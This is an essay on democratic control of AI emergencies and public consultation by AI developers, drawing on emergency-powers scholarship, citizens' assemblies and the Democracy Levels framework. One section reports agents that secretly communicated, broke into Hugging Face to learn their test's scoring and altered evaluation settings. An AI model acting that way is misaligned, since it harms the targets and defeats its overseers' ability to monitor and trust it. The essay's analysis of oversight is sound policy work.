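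After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress authorised military force within a week. The White House had asked for a general power to pre-empt terrorism, but Congress limited the authorisation to those connected with the attacks. In September 2008, during the financial crisis, the Treasury asked for $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets, with almost no conditions. The House of Representatives rejected one version, share prices fell sharply, and Congress passed another about two weeks after the original request. The final version added oversight, but it also gave the Treasury powers it hadn't requested, such as buying stakes in troubled firms. Posner and Vermeule summarise the pattern as the executive asking to take three steps forward and Congress letting it take two.

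This is good evidence for premise 1 in the first days of a crisis. If a sitting legislature acts too late, an assembly that has yet to send out its invitations will act much later. But Congress did change both laws within days, and both crises lasted far longer than the first response. People were still in detention in 2004, almost three years after the attacks, when the Supreme Court first ruled on the president's power to detain suspected enemy fighters.

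Officials in a hurry also rely on whatever law already exists. In 2008, they rescued the insurer AIG under a 1932 statute that allowed loans but not purchases, so they made what was in effect a purchase look like a loan. Posner and Vermeule use this case to show that old laws do little to constrain anyone. It also shows that officials look for a rule even when improvising, which is a reason to give them better rules.

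### Deliberating before the emergency

Elaine Scarry, a Harvard professor, thinks people don't have to choose between deliberating and acting quickly. In an interview about her book *Thinking in an Emergency*, quoted in The Rumpus' *Emergency Thinking* (2011), she said that governments often make a "spurious claim" that there is no time for ordinary deliberation. In *To paraphrase Dr Johnson*, Scarry explains that people can deliberate in advance, build the results into laws and protocols, and then act very quickly when they need to.

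A simple example of deliberating before an emergency is cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the technique for keeping someone alive when their heart stops. A trained stranger can start at once without looking for an expert, because other people worked out what to do years ago and she has practised it. *Three Models of Emergency Politics* (Honig, 2014) describes a larger example from Saskatchewan, Canada, where communities sign contracts to help each other in floods and fires and hold exercises every year. The contracts specify who brings what, because otherwise people might all bring shovels when they also need a rope.

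Scarry's most ambitious example is Switzerland, which built fallout shelters for all its inhabitants, while the United States built elaborate ones for its leaders. Frykholm (2012), in *Thinking in an Emergency, by Elaine Scarry*, reports Scarry's point that even the American plan needs the public's help, because the president can't reach the shelter unless other drivers pull over, which nobody has asked them to do.

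These cases show that preparation saves lives. They are weaker evidence for public deliberation, because a protocol contains only the thinking of the people who wrote it, as with CPR, which doctors designed. A company can write an excellent emergency plan without consulting outsiders, and its staff will act just as fast as if the public had helped write it. The Saskatchewan contracts are closer to what an advocate of deliberation needs, since the communities that have to carry them out also agreed to them.

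Some lawyers doubt that rules help much. Posner, in *Deference to the executive in the United States after September 11*, defends leaving security policy to the executive. He disputes the legal scholar Stephen Holmes's argument that leaders bound by rules make better decisions in a crisis than leaders free to do as they like. Hospital emergency departments are evidence for Holmes's view, because their staff follow protocols partly to avoid mistakes under pressure. Kahn, in *Democracy Won't Help*, a reply to Scarry, objects that no court can "make the people deliberate" and that the American public pays too little attention to politics. This objection is stronger against relying on the whole population than against relying on an assembly, which needs the attention of only a few dozen people for a few weeks.

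### Emergency powers that get harder to renew

Ackerman wrote *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) in response to the September 11 attacks. He accepts that the executive must act first. But he thinks terrorism rarely threatens the existence of an established democracy, so it doesn't justify the unlimited power that Schmitt had in mind. In his view, emergency powers should reassure the public and prevent a second attack, and then end.

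Under his plan, the executive could act alone for one week if the legislature is sitting, or two weeks if it is not. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. Each later extension would last two months and require a larger majority than the one before, up to 80%. The table shows what would happen after an attack on 1 March, with a sitting legislature of 100 members and a first extension of two months.

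| Period | Votes needed | Opponents needed to end the emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 March | None | Not applicable |
| 8 March–8 May | 51 | 50 |
| 8 May–8 July | 60 | 41 |
| 8 July–8 September | 70 | 31 |
| From 8 September, two months at a time | 80 | 21 |

A government with 55 seats could start the emergency without other parties' votes. To continue it, the government would need five votes from other parties in May, 15 in July and 25 in September. Ackerman expects this to make leaders behave better from the start, since they will soon need their opponents' votes. Leaders might also hide their mistakes for the same reason, so he would give opposition parties a majority on the committees overseeing the emergency, with immediate access to all documents. When the emergency ended, an inquiry led by the opposition would have to publish a report within a year.

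Ackerman's plan would also stop a government that lost the vote in September from declaring a new emergency the next morning and needing only 51 votes again. The threshold for a new emergency would come down only gradually, on the same timetable as it went up.

In South Africa's simpler version, parliament can approve an emergency for 21 days and extend it once for up to three months by a simple majority, but any further extension needs 60%. When Ackerman wrote, the governing party held 266 of the 400 seats, or 66.5%, so it could have renewed an emergency indefinitely by itself. With a 70% threshold, it would have needed 14 votes from other parties.

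India's experience shows what such limits are meant to prevent. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi suspended fundamental rights at midnight on 25 June 1975. Her government cut off electricity to opposition newspapers and detained thousands of people without charge, according to an Amnesty International USA extract from Scarry's book *Thinking in an Emergency*. The emergency lasted 21 months.

Vermeule (2006), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, replies that Ackerman's account of the problem rules out his own solution, because politicians who exploit panic to gain power have little reason to pass a law that stops them. Ackerman considers a constitutional amendment hopeless in the United States and suggests an ordinary statute instead. Posner and Vermeule point out that Congress passed several statutes to restrain presidents after the Watergate scandal of the 1970s, but mostly lacked the will to enforce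 them.

Ackerman relies on legislators rather than citizens chosen by lottery, but his timetable would suit an assembly. Each extension gives legislators two months to decide on the next one, with a known end date. The streamlined assembly described earlier, which takes 54 days, could report just before each vote. Undecided legislators might find its report useful, whatever it concluded.

### Deliberating during the pandemic

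Scarry's deliberation takes place before an emergency and Ackerman's inquiry afterwards. The COVID-19 pandemic tested whether the public can also deliberate during an emergency.

In May 2020, the British government began a trial on the Isle of Wight of a contact-tracing app, which warns people who have been near someone infected. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Why the government must engage the public on its COVID-19 response* notes that, as far as public information showed, officials had not involved the public in the app's initial development. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies data and AI, then tried to involve the public quickly. *Confidence in a crisis?* (2020) describes how the institute and three partners asked 28 people how the government should use such technology to bring the country out of lockdown.

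The participants met online seven times in three weeks, for just over nine hours in total, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *A rapid online deliberation on COVID-19 technologies* (2020). They discussed contact tracing, symptom-tracking apps and immunity certificates. Nine hours is far less than the OECD's four-day minimum. While they deliberated, news broke that the government's chief adviser had travelled during lockdown, and evidence emerged that the virus was hitting ethnic minorities especially hard. The institute says that participants' views changed as the pandemic spread and the government responded.

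Participants raised concerns that required no knowledge of how an app measures the distance between two phones. They wanted the government to publish its evidence and complained about how little it had disclosed about the trial. They also wanted equal access to the technology for everyone and protection against surveillance and profiling of particular groups. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Rapid, online deliberation on COVID-19 technologies* adds that immunity certificates should not become "a gateway to privileges".

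The exercise's effect is harder to judge. Its organisers, Traverse, Ada Lovelace Institute, Involve and Bang the Table, aimed in part to produce findings in time to inform policy. The government dropped the first app in June, but mainly because it failed to detect most iPhones. The full report, with a ten-point checklist, took longer to publish than the participants had taken to deliberate. It came out on 17 August, about five weeks before the second app was launched across England and Wales, which was early enough to affect the rules for using the app but probably too late to affect its design.

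The pandemic also disrupted assemblies on other subjects. Climate Assembly UK moved its last weekend of meetings online and finished in May 2020, while Ireland suspended its assembly on gender equality and later resumed it online. As in Canada, members could continue without meeting in person, but the organisers had to redesign the process first. An assembly that might have to sit during an emergency should therefore rehearse its backup arrangements. If a cyberattack made the internet unreliable, for example, it might need to meet in person.

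Advocates of deliberation concluded that governments should consult people early in a crisis, because temporary measures tend to last. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *It's complicated* says that once a technology is out of the box, "it's hard to put back". The experiment supports a limited version of this conclusion. The participants could not have influenced the start of the lockdown in March, which the government had to decide in days. But the government had several months to decide how an app should handle people's data, and 28 people formed a view on that in three weeks.

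### Four tasks in an AI emergency

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, applies a similar distinction to AI by separating four tasks. Xiyue argues that an assembly is well suited to deciding beforehand what society values and how much risk it will accept, and to judging afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Experts have to diagnose the incident, because that takes specialised knowledge and speed, and sharing the details with an assembly could be dangerous. Officials have to choose the response, within limits an assembly has helped to set.

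The July break-in is a good test of this division. In an investigation published in August, METR found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating with one another when OpenAI believed they were isolated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test they were taking. On 19 July, according to OpenAI, five agents also ran commands on its own research computers and changed evaluation settings.

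| Task | When | Question in July 2026 | Who could answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting values | Before | How much risk may a company take when it tests agents that can hack? | An assembly |
| Diagnosing the incident | During | What did the agents reach, and do they still have access? | Experts who can see the records |
| Choosing a response | During | What should the company shut down, and for how long? | Staff and officials, within agreed limits |
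| Reviewing conduct | Afterwards | Did OpenAI take enough care and tell people soon enough? | An assembly, using the experts' findings |

A public rule made in advance could have specified how soon a company must tell the victim, the government and the public, and whether it may keep a pause in training secret, as OpenAI did. It could also have required the company to get outside approval before resuming training, or to monitor its agents at all times. METR reported in October that when two outside researchers began testing OpenAI's monitoring, the company was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

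An assembly could even help with the decision to shut a system down, although it would not be there to make it. Suppose staff see signs of a break-in but aren't sure. If it is real, pausing prevents serious harm, and if not, the pause wastes money and time. An assembly could decide in advance how many unnecessary pauses are worth accepting to stop one real break-in. Call this number *r*, and let *p* be the probability that the break-in is real. Staff should pause whenever the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

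*p* × *r* > 1 − *p*, which means *p* > 1/(*r* + 1)

If the assembly would accept 20 unnecessary pauses for each necessary one, staff should pause whenever they think the probability that a pause is needed is above about 5%. If it would accept only four, the threshold is 20%. Engineers who put the probability at 10% would pause under the first rule and continue under the second. They would still have to estimate the probability, and a company that wanted to continue could pressure them to keep it low.

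Only experts could have found out what the agents had done. METR had to establish how hundreds of agents behaved and reasoned before it could say anything about their motives. An assembly could not have done this in July, and briefing its members on the weaknesses the agents had exploited might have helped other attackers.

A later review would have had plenty of time. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, four months after the break-in, and alleged that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A court can decide whether OpenAI broke the law, and an assembly could ask whether the company should have run such a test, whether it was right to keep the pause secret, and what it owed Hugging Face. Members would have to guard against hindsight, since a precaution can look obvious once everyone knows what went wrong. Organisers could help by first showing them only what OpenAI's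 staff knew at the time.

The review would be fairer if an assembly had also done the first task. Otherwise, OpenAI could reasonably complain that people were judging it by standards they had invented afterwards.

### Emergencies that nobody foresaw

Rules made in advance may not fit the emergency that happens. A company might have a careful plan for one agent that escapes from a test and still be unprepared for 700 acting together. Scarry's examples are mostly dangers people already understand, such as heart attacks and floods. Honig contrasts them with the AIDS epidemic of the 1980s, which was unexpected and which the US government largely neglected. No protocol existed, and activists had to protest before officials would treat the epidemic as an emergency.

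This objection is serious for detailed instructions but less so for rules about authority. Ackerman's timetable specifies who may act, for how long and with whose approval, without mentioning bombs or poison gas, so it would work for an attack of a kind nobody had imagined. Even Schmitt thought a constitution could specify who should act. A rule for AI could likewise apply whenever a model acts outside the systems its developer has allowed it to use, whatever the model does there. This broad rule would produce more false alarms than a narrow one, but the public could reasonably decide to accept them.

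Officials may still face a case in which following the rule would be disastrous. Ackerman discusses a suggestion by the legal scholars Oren Gross and Mark Tushnet that officials should then break the law openly and let their fellow citizens decide afterwards whether to approve. An assembly would be a natural body to make that decision. Ackerman fears that officials who make a virtue of breaking the law will stir up panic so they can keep breaking it. A rule could reduce this danger by allowing officials to depart from it only for a few days, and only if they publish their reasons.

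Someone also has to write the rule before anyone needs it, and Posner and Vermeule doubt that legislators will bother. An assembly partly avoids this problem because its members' job is to consider the rule, so they don't need a lobby or a party to take an interest. They would also have the impartiality that Posner and Vermeule describe, since nobody would know which company would have the next accident. But unless the assembly has power of its own, a legislature or company must still adopt what it recommends. Congress was willing to restrain presidents soon after Watergate but later lost that will, so the best time to propose rules for future AI emergencies is probably just after one has happened.

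### Emergencies that do not end

AI may advance so quickly that one emergency follows another. In 2026, the US government restricted Fable 5 on 12 June, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI slowed its Astra model on 7 August. If each event had justified two months of emergency powers, those powers would have continued without a break from June until October.

Frykholm cites the political scientist Clinton Rossiter, who argued in the mid-twentieth century that nuclear weapons had created a "chronic emergency" in which citizens would keep giving up power to their leaders. Posner (2020), in *The Executive Unbound, Pandemic Edition*, describes four possible systems of crisis government. In the last, "We're Always in Crisis", emergencies follow one another without a break, and the executive is at its most powerful. Posner did not think the United States had reached that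 point, but he believed that each crisis exposes a gap in the government's powers, which Congress fills by giving the executive more power.

Ackerman says his plan for emergency powers makes most sense for countries where attacks are occasional, and that no legal structure can protect civil liberties if attacks become too frequent. The plan's rising thresholds for legislative approval would make it harder for a government to present an old emergency as a new one, but a real disaster every few months could persuade 80% of legislators each time.

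A long emergency weakens the case for skipping deliberation. A government can say it has no time to consult anyone on the night of a break-in, but not when it has held a power for a year. If AI causes an emergency every month, the public has good reason to set the rules for the next one now, and it will have many chances to correct them.

A standing assembly could review any such rules before each extension. Frequent review would make sense if, as the government might argue, AI changes too fast for the rules to last. In Ackerman's timetable, legislators hold their fourth vote on an emergency just over six months after it began. South Korea took about four months to consult its citizens on two nuclear reactors.

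## The difference between being consulted and deciding

Premise 4 of the sceptical argument is that even a timely public judgment has no authority over the companies that decide. Bolt (November 2026) reported in *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, admitted that "no one" had elected him but did not think voters should decide AI's future. Developers do ask the public for its views, though, and their record gives some idea of how much difference asking makes.

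### Six levels of public power

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) defines six "Democracy Levels", L0 to L5, that range from having no say to having full control. The idea comes from the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, where control passes in stages from the driver to the car. The table applies the Democracy Levels to one decision, the safety conditions that a model must meet before a company releases it.

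| Level | Who sets the conditions | How the company could still get its way |
|---|---|---|
| L0, unilateral | The company's leaders write them. | They already decide everything. |
| L1, informing | An assembly recommends conditions. The leaders read its report and write their own. | Ignore the report. |
| L2, specifying | The assembly writes conditions that staff can apply as they stand. These take effect unless, say, two-thirds of the board reject them within a fortnight and publish their reasons. | Use the veto. |
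| L3, binding | The assembly's conditions take effect and the board has no veto, unless a procedure agreed beforehand finds them impossible or illegal. | Never ask an assembly. |
| L4, initiating | Any test that finds a dangerous new ability automatically convenes an assembly, whose conditions are binding. | Argue that the test found no such ability. |
| L5, control of the rules | Public bodies, which check one another, also decide what convenes an assembly, who sits on it and how the rules can change. | Persuade those bodies. |

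At L2, unlike L1, the company can no longer quietly reinterpret what the assembly meant, because it has to accept the conditions or use its veto. L3 removes the veto but lets the company choose which questions the public decides, so it could hand over harmless ones and decide the rest itself.

L4 also saves time, because nobody has to spend months arguing over whether to hold an assembly. Under an L4 rule, OpenAI's finding about its Astra model on the night of 6 August 2026 would have triggered an assembly the next morning. A standing assembly might have had just enough time to finish in the 27 days before the release.

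Each level applies to a single decision, so the same developer could be at L4 for how its chatbot discusses elections and at L0 for what it releases. A binding decision can also expire, for example after two years or when a model passes a certain test. The levels don't measure a decision's importance, so even a binding public vote on a chatbot's name would be L3. Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for handing over power is strongest when a decision greatly affects people who did not make it and cannot reasonably avoid it. One of their examples is the safety threshold for releasing increasingly capable models.

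### When a binding decision does harm

Ovadya and colleagues don't recommend the highest level for every decision. Suppose a company promises to adopt whatever release conditions an online panel writes, and the panel spends an hour on them without seeing a single test result. It might require the model to be "completely safe", which no model is. The company would then have to stop releasing models or decide for itself what the words meant. If it decided for itself, it would have as much power as before, but with the public's apparent approval. A rival could also fill the panel with supporters to obstruct the company, or the panel might approve a model that the company's engineers wanted to hold back.

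Ovadya and colleagues would therefore assess the quality of the process before giving it power. They ask whether the participants represent the population, know the relevant facts and have time to think. The process should withstand manipulation and be open to outside checks, and its decision should be specific enough to carry out.

For example, their assessment of the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that drafts group statements, found that it gives participants no information about the issue, that people could skew the result by misstating their opinions, and that nobody could implement its statements directly. Staff can correct for such faults at L1, but at L3 they would have to carry out the decision anyway.

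The company must also be able to delegate. Its staff have to give the assembly the information it needs and build the results into their work, and the company needs some legal or technical means of binding itself to the outcome. The third requirement is public trust. People have to know the process exists and be willing to take part, and someone outside the company has to notice if it breaks its promise. These requirements affect one another, because a binding decision that turns out badly would make people trust the next one less.

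Several of these authors have a professional interest in public input. One works for Remesh, which sells collective dialogue software, and two work for Meta. They still rate the consultations by Anthropic and Meta no higher than L1.

### Anthropic's two constitutions

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit working on public input into technology, invited about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants voted on proposed rules in Polis and could add their own. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 each. The company wanted a cross-section of American adults but admitted only people who had recently talked and read about generative AI, because people who hadn't were confused in a trial run.

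CIP then removed statements it considered hateful, irrelevant, duplicate or technically impossible, among other things, which left 275. Anthropic kept those with enough support in both opinion groups Polis had found, merged similar ones, and reworded them so it could train a model on them.

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution were already in the one Anthropic's staff had written. The public put more weight on balanced information and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained two small models, one on each text. They did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people found them equally helpful, but the model trained on the public's rules showed less bias on all nine social dimensions measured. Few consultations can be compared this well with what would have happened without them.

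But these were research models, and Claude kept the in-house constitution. Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic later used one of the public's clauses to train a deployed model. Anthropic's March 2024 documentation for Claude 3 describes the clause as a principle about respecting disability rights. The public's rule on disability had no close match in the in-house text, so Anthropic probably would not have added the principle at that point without the exercise. The consultation therefore had a small effect on the product.

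Ovadya and colleagues place the project at L1. They say it could have reached L2 if Anthropic had decided in advance how it would edit the results and on what grounds it could reject them. A binding promise to adopt the results could have made it L3.

The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 is much more important to its products. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) calls it a crucial part of training, and *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes itself as "the final authority on our vision for Claude". It credits Anthropic staff, several Claude models and "many other contributors", and thanks outside reviewers. Willison counted fifteen reviewers, including two Catholic clergymen. Advice from invited reviewers leaves a document at L0, because they do not represent the public and the company decides what to accept.

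Anthropic had held its mass interviews with Claude users the month before, but it did not publish the findings until March. In the foreword to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company's president, Daniela Amodei, uses the interviews to illustrate how AI already benefits individuals. According to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page, the team responsible turns its research into changes to Claude's behaviour, but this describes the team's work in general and doesn't show what these interviews changed.

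### OpenAI's grants and survey

OpenAI started by funding outside experiments, offering ten grants of $100,000 each in May 2023 under its Democratic Inputs to AI programme. The programme funded the two-week collective dialogues on medical advice, vaccines and wars. OpenAI said in its announcement that the experiments were not meant to bind it, at least for now. It was looking for methods rather than rules, so the experiments produced little to compare with what it would have done anyway. The clearest effect was a new team, Collective Alignment, which OpenAI said in January 2024 it was forming to continue the work.

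OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) mentions pilot studies with about 1,000 people. The company then reported a fuller exercise in August 2025. In that exercise, described in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between five and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained their choice. OpenAI designed the study to reveal individual preferences, so participants gave opinions rather than deliberating.

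An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's written principles for how its models should behave. Its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. This doesn't show that the public approved of the Spec, because OpenAI had not asked participants to read it. The ranking model had also learned from data about human preferences, which may have raised the figure.

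The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and software drafted changes to the Spec in response. OpenAI reviewed the drafts internally and did not check the final proposals with participants. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company clarified its rules on political content, declined to allow tailored political content, and postponed a change on erotica.

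It is hard to tell which changes the public caused, because OpenAI says its reviewers also considered product changes "already in flight". For instance, OpenAI wrote in its first Model Spec, in May 2024, that it was exploring whether to allow sexual content in age-appropriate settings. If it had approved erotica after the survey, it could have credited the public with a change it was already considering.

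The refusal to allow tailored political content shows more clearly that OpenAI made the final decision. Participants' preferences favored allowing it, but OpenAI worried about mass manipulation. OpenAI may well have been right, since participants judged answers one at a time and had no particular reason to consider how a million tailored messages might affect an election.

OpenAI says it is less likely to accept changes to rules near the top of the Model Spec's hierarchy, so the public has the least influence over the rules that override the others. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as one way to help keep humanity in control of AI, which is a lot to expect of an L1 process.

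### Meta's Community Forums

Meta's consultations are the most deliberative of the three. They are deliberative polls with online discussion in groups of eight to ten, and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab helps design and run them. The table shows the four largest, with the changes Meta attributed to them on pages it last updated in March 2026.

| Forum | Participants | Changes Meta names |
|---|---|---|
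| Bullying in virtual reality, 2022 | More than 6,000 in 32 countries | "Mute assist", a speech-detection tool for public virtual worlds |
| AI chatbots, 2023 | 1,545 in four countries | User notifications, an approach to chatbot memory, a more neutral default |
| AI agents, 2024 | 887 in five countries | None |
| AI agents, 2025, with five other companies | 503 in two countries | None |

In 2023, participants in Meta's forum overwhelmingly agreed that chatbots should use past conversations as long as users knew about it. According to Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, this result informed the company's strategy on memory. But OpenAI, which had not taken part in the forum, began testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024, so Meta would probably have introduced it anyway. The evidence that the forum affected a decision is stronger for the neutral default. Meta says the forum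 helped a team of designers and product experts decide on it, which suggests that the team had not made up its mind. Consultation may have the most effect on questions that divide a company's own staff.

The forum may also have been good for the industry's image. Broxmeyer (2024), Meta's governance director, reports in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that most participants in every country thought AI's impact had been positive, and that this view became more common as they deliberated. Participants may have changed their minds because they learned something, but a company would be less keen to repeat a forum that left participants less positive about AI.

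After the second forum on AI, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* promised that Meta would share more about how it acts on the results. Yet Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* and *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* list what participants said but name no product that changed as a result. Meta says public input can take time to influence decisions, which is a reasonable excuse for the forum held in November 2025 but a weaker one for the forum held in October 2024.

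The questions also assumed some of the answers. One of the two in 2024 was "How should AI agents provide proactive, personalized experiences to users?" People who thought agents should not do this had to dispute the question's premise. In its account of the results, Meta looks forward to AI that is "more tailored to the needs of the individual".

At least one company that took part in the 2025 forum found its existing plans confirmed. In the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, Joelle Pineau of the AI company Cohere says the results "underscore the importance of our key focus areas", which Cohere was presumably working on already.

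The 2024 forum had a control group of 1,033 people, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025). This let researchers test whether deliberation had changed participants' opinions, but they had no equivalent way to test its effect on Meta's decisions. Ovadya and colleagues place the AI forums at L1, although Meta accepts binding rulings on individual posts from its Oversight Board.

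### Legitimacy without power

Critics use the term "participation washing" for consultation that takes people's time and ideas without giving them power. *Participatory AI* (2025) cites a review of research in the field that found most projects informed or consulted people instead of sharing control with them. *The urban right to AI* (2026) similarly argues that the public gives feedback "without decision rights", typically after experts have set the objectives.

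A company gains from consulting the public even if it changes nothing, because it can tell lawmakers and customers that the public helped to shape its product. To persuade companies to share power, Ovadya and colleagues argue that democratic systems would cost them much less than reacting to regulation, a forced break-up or a loss of public trust. But if an L1 consultation is enough to keep regulators away, a company has little reason to go further.

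Pandey and Saxena (2026) argue in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* that people can be consulted without influencing a decision even when officials mean well. They analysed 22 documents about AI and surveillance in three American places: a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, a police surveillance programme in Detroit and an ordinance on surveillance technology in Oakland. Institutions record participation in forms they can process, such as attendance figures and coded comments. These forms can accommodate a request for a clearer notice but not a demand that the system not be used at all, so such demands tend to disappear from the record. In Detroit, officials fully documented a formal process, but the public's input changed nothing.

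They also think that repeatedly ignoring people is itself a harm to them. Their example is Tawana Petty, who described herself as "beyond exhausted" after years of organising against facial recognition in Detroit.

Pandey and Saxena studied public agencies, whose systems people often cannot avoid, so their findings may not apply fully to chatbots. But the developers' consultations similarly limited what the public was asked. Anthropic asked for rules for a chatbot, OpenAI asked people to rank answers it had prepared, and Meta asked how AI should behave. None asked whether the company should train or release a particular model. CIP's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, written by supporters of such consultations, concedes that while people debate how much freedom to give AI agents, "deployment is happening right now, and decisions are de facto being made".

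If the companies mainly wanted legitimacy, they have not gained much. Few Americans in Anthropic's own survey trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI. Most of the public has probably never heard of these consultations, though lawmakers may have.

### Practice for later decisions

Ovadya and colleagues reply that organisations and the public need to build "democratic muscle" and that taking on too much at once can backfire. Anthropic's first attempt supports them. Its early models were so cautious that they responded to "hey" with an apology. The company also realised too late that some of the public's rules had little to do with the prompts it was using for training. If it had promised to put the public's constitution straight into Claude, it would have committed itself before it knew how to do it. Anthropic published what went wrong, and the academic paper *Collective Constitutional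 AI* (2024) set out the method for others to use.

This explains why the first consultations were not binding, but it explains less well why later ones weren't either. To move from L1 to L2, a company mainly has to publish a rule saying when it may reject the result, and ask for a result specific enough to apply. The move takes no new software. None of the AI consultations described here reached L2. A little over two years after its experiment, Anthropic relied on its own staff and on invited reviewers for its most important statement of Claude's values.

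In Anthropic's defence, it is hard to see how a crowd could draft its new constitution, which is a long explanation of how Claude should weigh competing considerations. The earlier one was a list of 58 principles, which a thousand people could plausibly have written together. Even so, an assembly could have considered a few of the main choices in the new one, such as ranking human oversight above Claude's own ethical judgment.

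Consulting people on questions such as whether a chatbot should remember their conversations may not prepare a company well for letting an assembly decide on a release. The assembly would have to examine confidential test results, and its decision might cost the company months of sales.

### Telling influence from coincidence

Companies that report how often they did what the public asked can give a very misleading picture of the public's influence. Suppose a company has 20 decisions to make, and the public agrees with its existing plans on 16 of them, the same 80% that OpenAI found. The company could ignore the consultation completely and still report that it followed the public 80% of the time. If it changed its mind on three of the other four, the figure would be 95%. Only the four decisions where the public disagreed with the company's plans show whether the public had any influence.

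To identify the changes a consultation caused, outsiders need to know what the company was already planning. The company could give its plans to an independent body before the consultation, much as medical researchers register the aims of a trial before they have any results. The body would later publish the plans alongside the public's answers, the final decisions and the reasons for each refusal. In OpenAI's case, this would have shown which changes were already under way and which the public caused.

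Clarifying a sentence in its principles costs a company almost nothing, so it is weak evidence of public influence. Delaying a profitable release because an assembly asked for more tests would be much stronger evidence.

Letting the public reopen a decision would give people more power than consultation does. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that democratic control includes the ability to revoke consent, so people need a way to raise problems together after a system is in use. A company that only wanted approval for a launch would have little reason to provide a way to do this.

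If consultations really are practice for sharing power, companies should also be willing to say what power they intend to share, for example by naming the decisions they plan to move to L2 and giving a date. A developer could start by letting an assembly write one condition for its next release, which would apply unless the board publicly rejected it. Outsiders would learn most if the assembly chose a condition the company disliked.

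## How an AI company could bind itself to public decisions

None of the developers' consultations on AI was binding, but Facebook (now Meta) once promised that its users could overrule it. They never managed to, mostly because of how Facebook had written the promise.

### Facebook's user votes

In February 2009, Facebook changed its terms so that it could keep using people's information indefinitely after they left the site. Users and privacy groups protested, and the company backed down and promised users a say in future changes. Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos describe the process in *A Democracy called Facebook*. Facebook would publish a proposal and take comments for 30 days. If 7,000 people commented, users had a week to vote. The result was binding if at least 30% of active users voted, and advisory otherwise.

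Facebook made twelve proposals in three years. It put the first, which set up the voting system, straight to a vote, and 74% approved. Only two others attracted enough comments to trigger a vote. In June 2012, 87% of voters rejected a new data policy, but turnout was too low to bind the company, and Facebook adopted the policy anyway. That November, it proposed to abolish the votes. Of the 668,872 voters, 589,141 wanted to keep the existing policies. Schrage announced for Facebook in *Our Site Governance Vote* that less than 1% of its more than one billion users had voted, and that the changes would take effect that day.

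Turnout was about 0.06%, or one user in 1,600. Some of the low turnout was due to apathy, but five features of the design made the binding clause almost impossible to use.

Facebook had set the threshold for a binding vote as a share of its users, so the number of voters required rose from about 66 million for the first vote to 318 million for the last, roughly the population of the United States. In June 2012, Schrage acknowledged in *The Facebook Site Governance Vote* that the company had kept the same rules while it grew from 200 million users to more than 900 million.

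When turnout fell short, Facebook got its way, so not voting in effect supported the company. Facebook was also responsible for publicizing the votes. It says it told users by email and in their news feeds, but some complained that the message had gone to a spam folder or arrived after voting closed. Researchers had shown in an experiment on 61 million users that messages on Facebook could raise turnout in the 2010 US congressional elections. According to Engelmann and colleagues, the company did not use such effective methods for its own votes. If the old policy had stayed in force whenever turnout was too low, Facebook would have had a strong reason to get people to vote.

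Users also had to accept or reject each proposal whole. The last proposal combined an end to voting with new message filters and the sharing of data with Instagram, so nobody could approve the filters and keep the vote. Facebook could also abolish the right to vote by the same procedure it used to change any other rule.

### A sample in place of a turnout rule

Facebook could have drawn 1,000 users by lottery and paid them to study the changes for a weekend and then vote. Turnout among the other billion would not have mattered. If everyone invited had taken part, the result would probably have been within about three percentage points of what all users would have decided after the same preparation.

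A sample raises a different problem, authorisation. Few users voted in 2012, but all of them could have, whereas nobody asked the billion users outside the sample whether 1,000 strangers could decide for them. Courts can use juries because the law gives jurors their power, but a company's panel has only the power the company gives it.

A company can let a panel veto the release of a model without asking the public's permission, because the decision is currently the company's to make. Letting the panel approve a dangerous release is harder to justify, because the people at risk never authorised the panel to accept the risk for them. A company should therefore treat a panel's approval as lifting its own ban on a release, and not as a defence against regulators or people the model harms.

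### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's next attempt, the Oversight Board, can make binding rulings on individual posts but can only advise Meta on general policy. Ovadya and colleagues point out that Meta did not design the Board to represent the public. Its members are mostly lawyers, journalists, academics and former politicians.

In January 2021, Facebook suspended Donald Trump's account without saying for how long. Four months later, the Oversight Board upheld the suspension but said Facebook could not leave it open-ended. The ruling was binding, but it let Facebook decide the length of the suspension, and the company chose two years.

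Meta can easily obey rulings on posts because they are specific, and restoring a post takes moments and costs almost nothing. A ruling that delayed a new AI model for three months could cost a developer billions of dollars, so it would need much stronger safeguards to stop the company from ignoring it.

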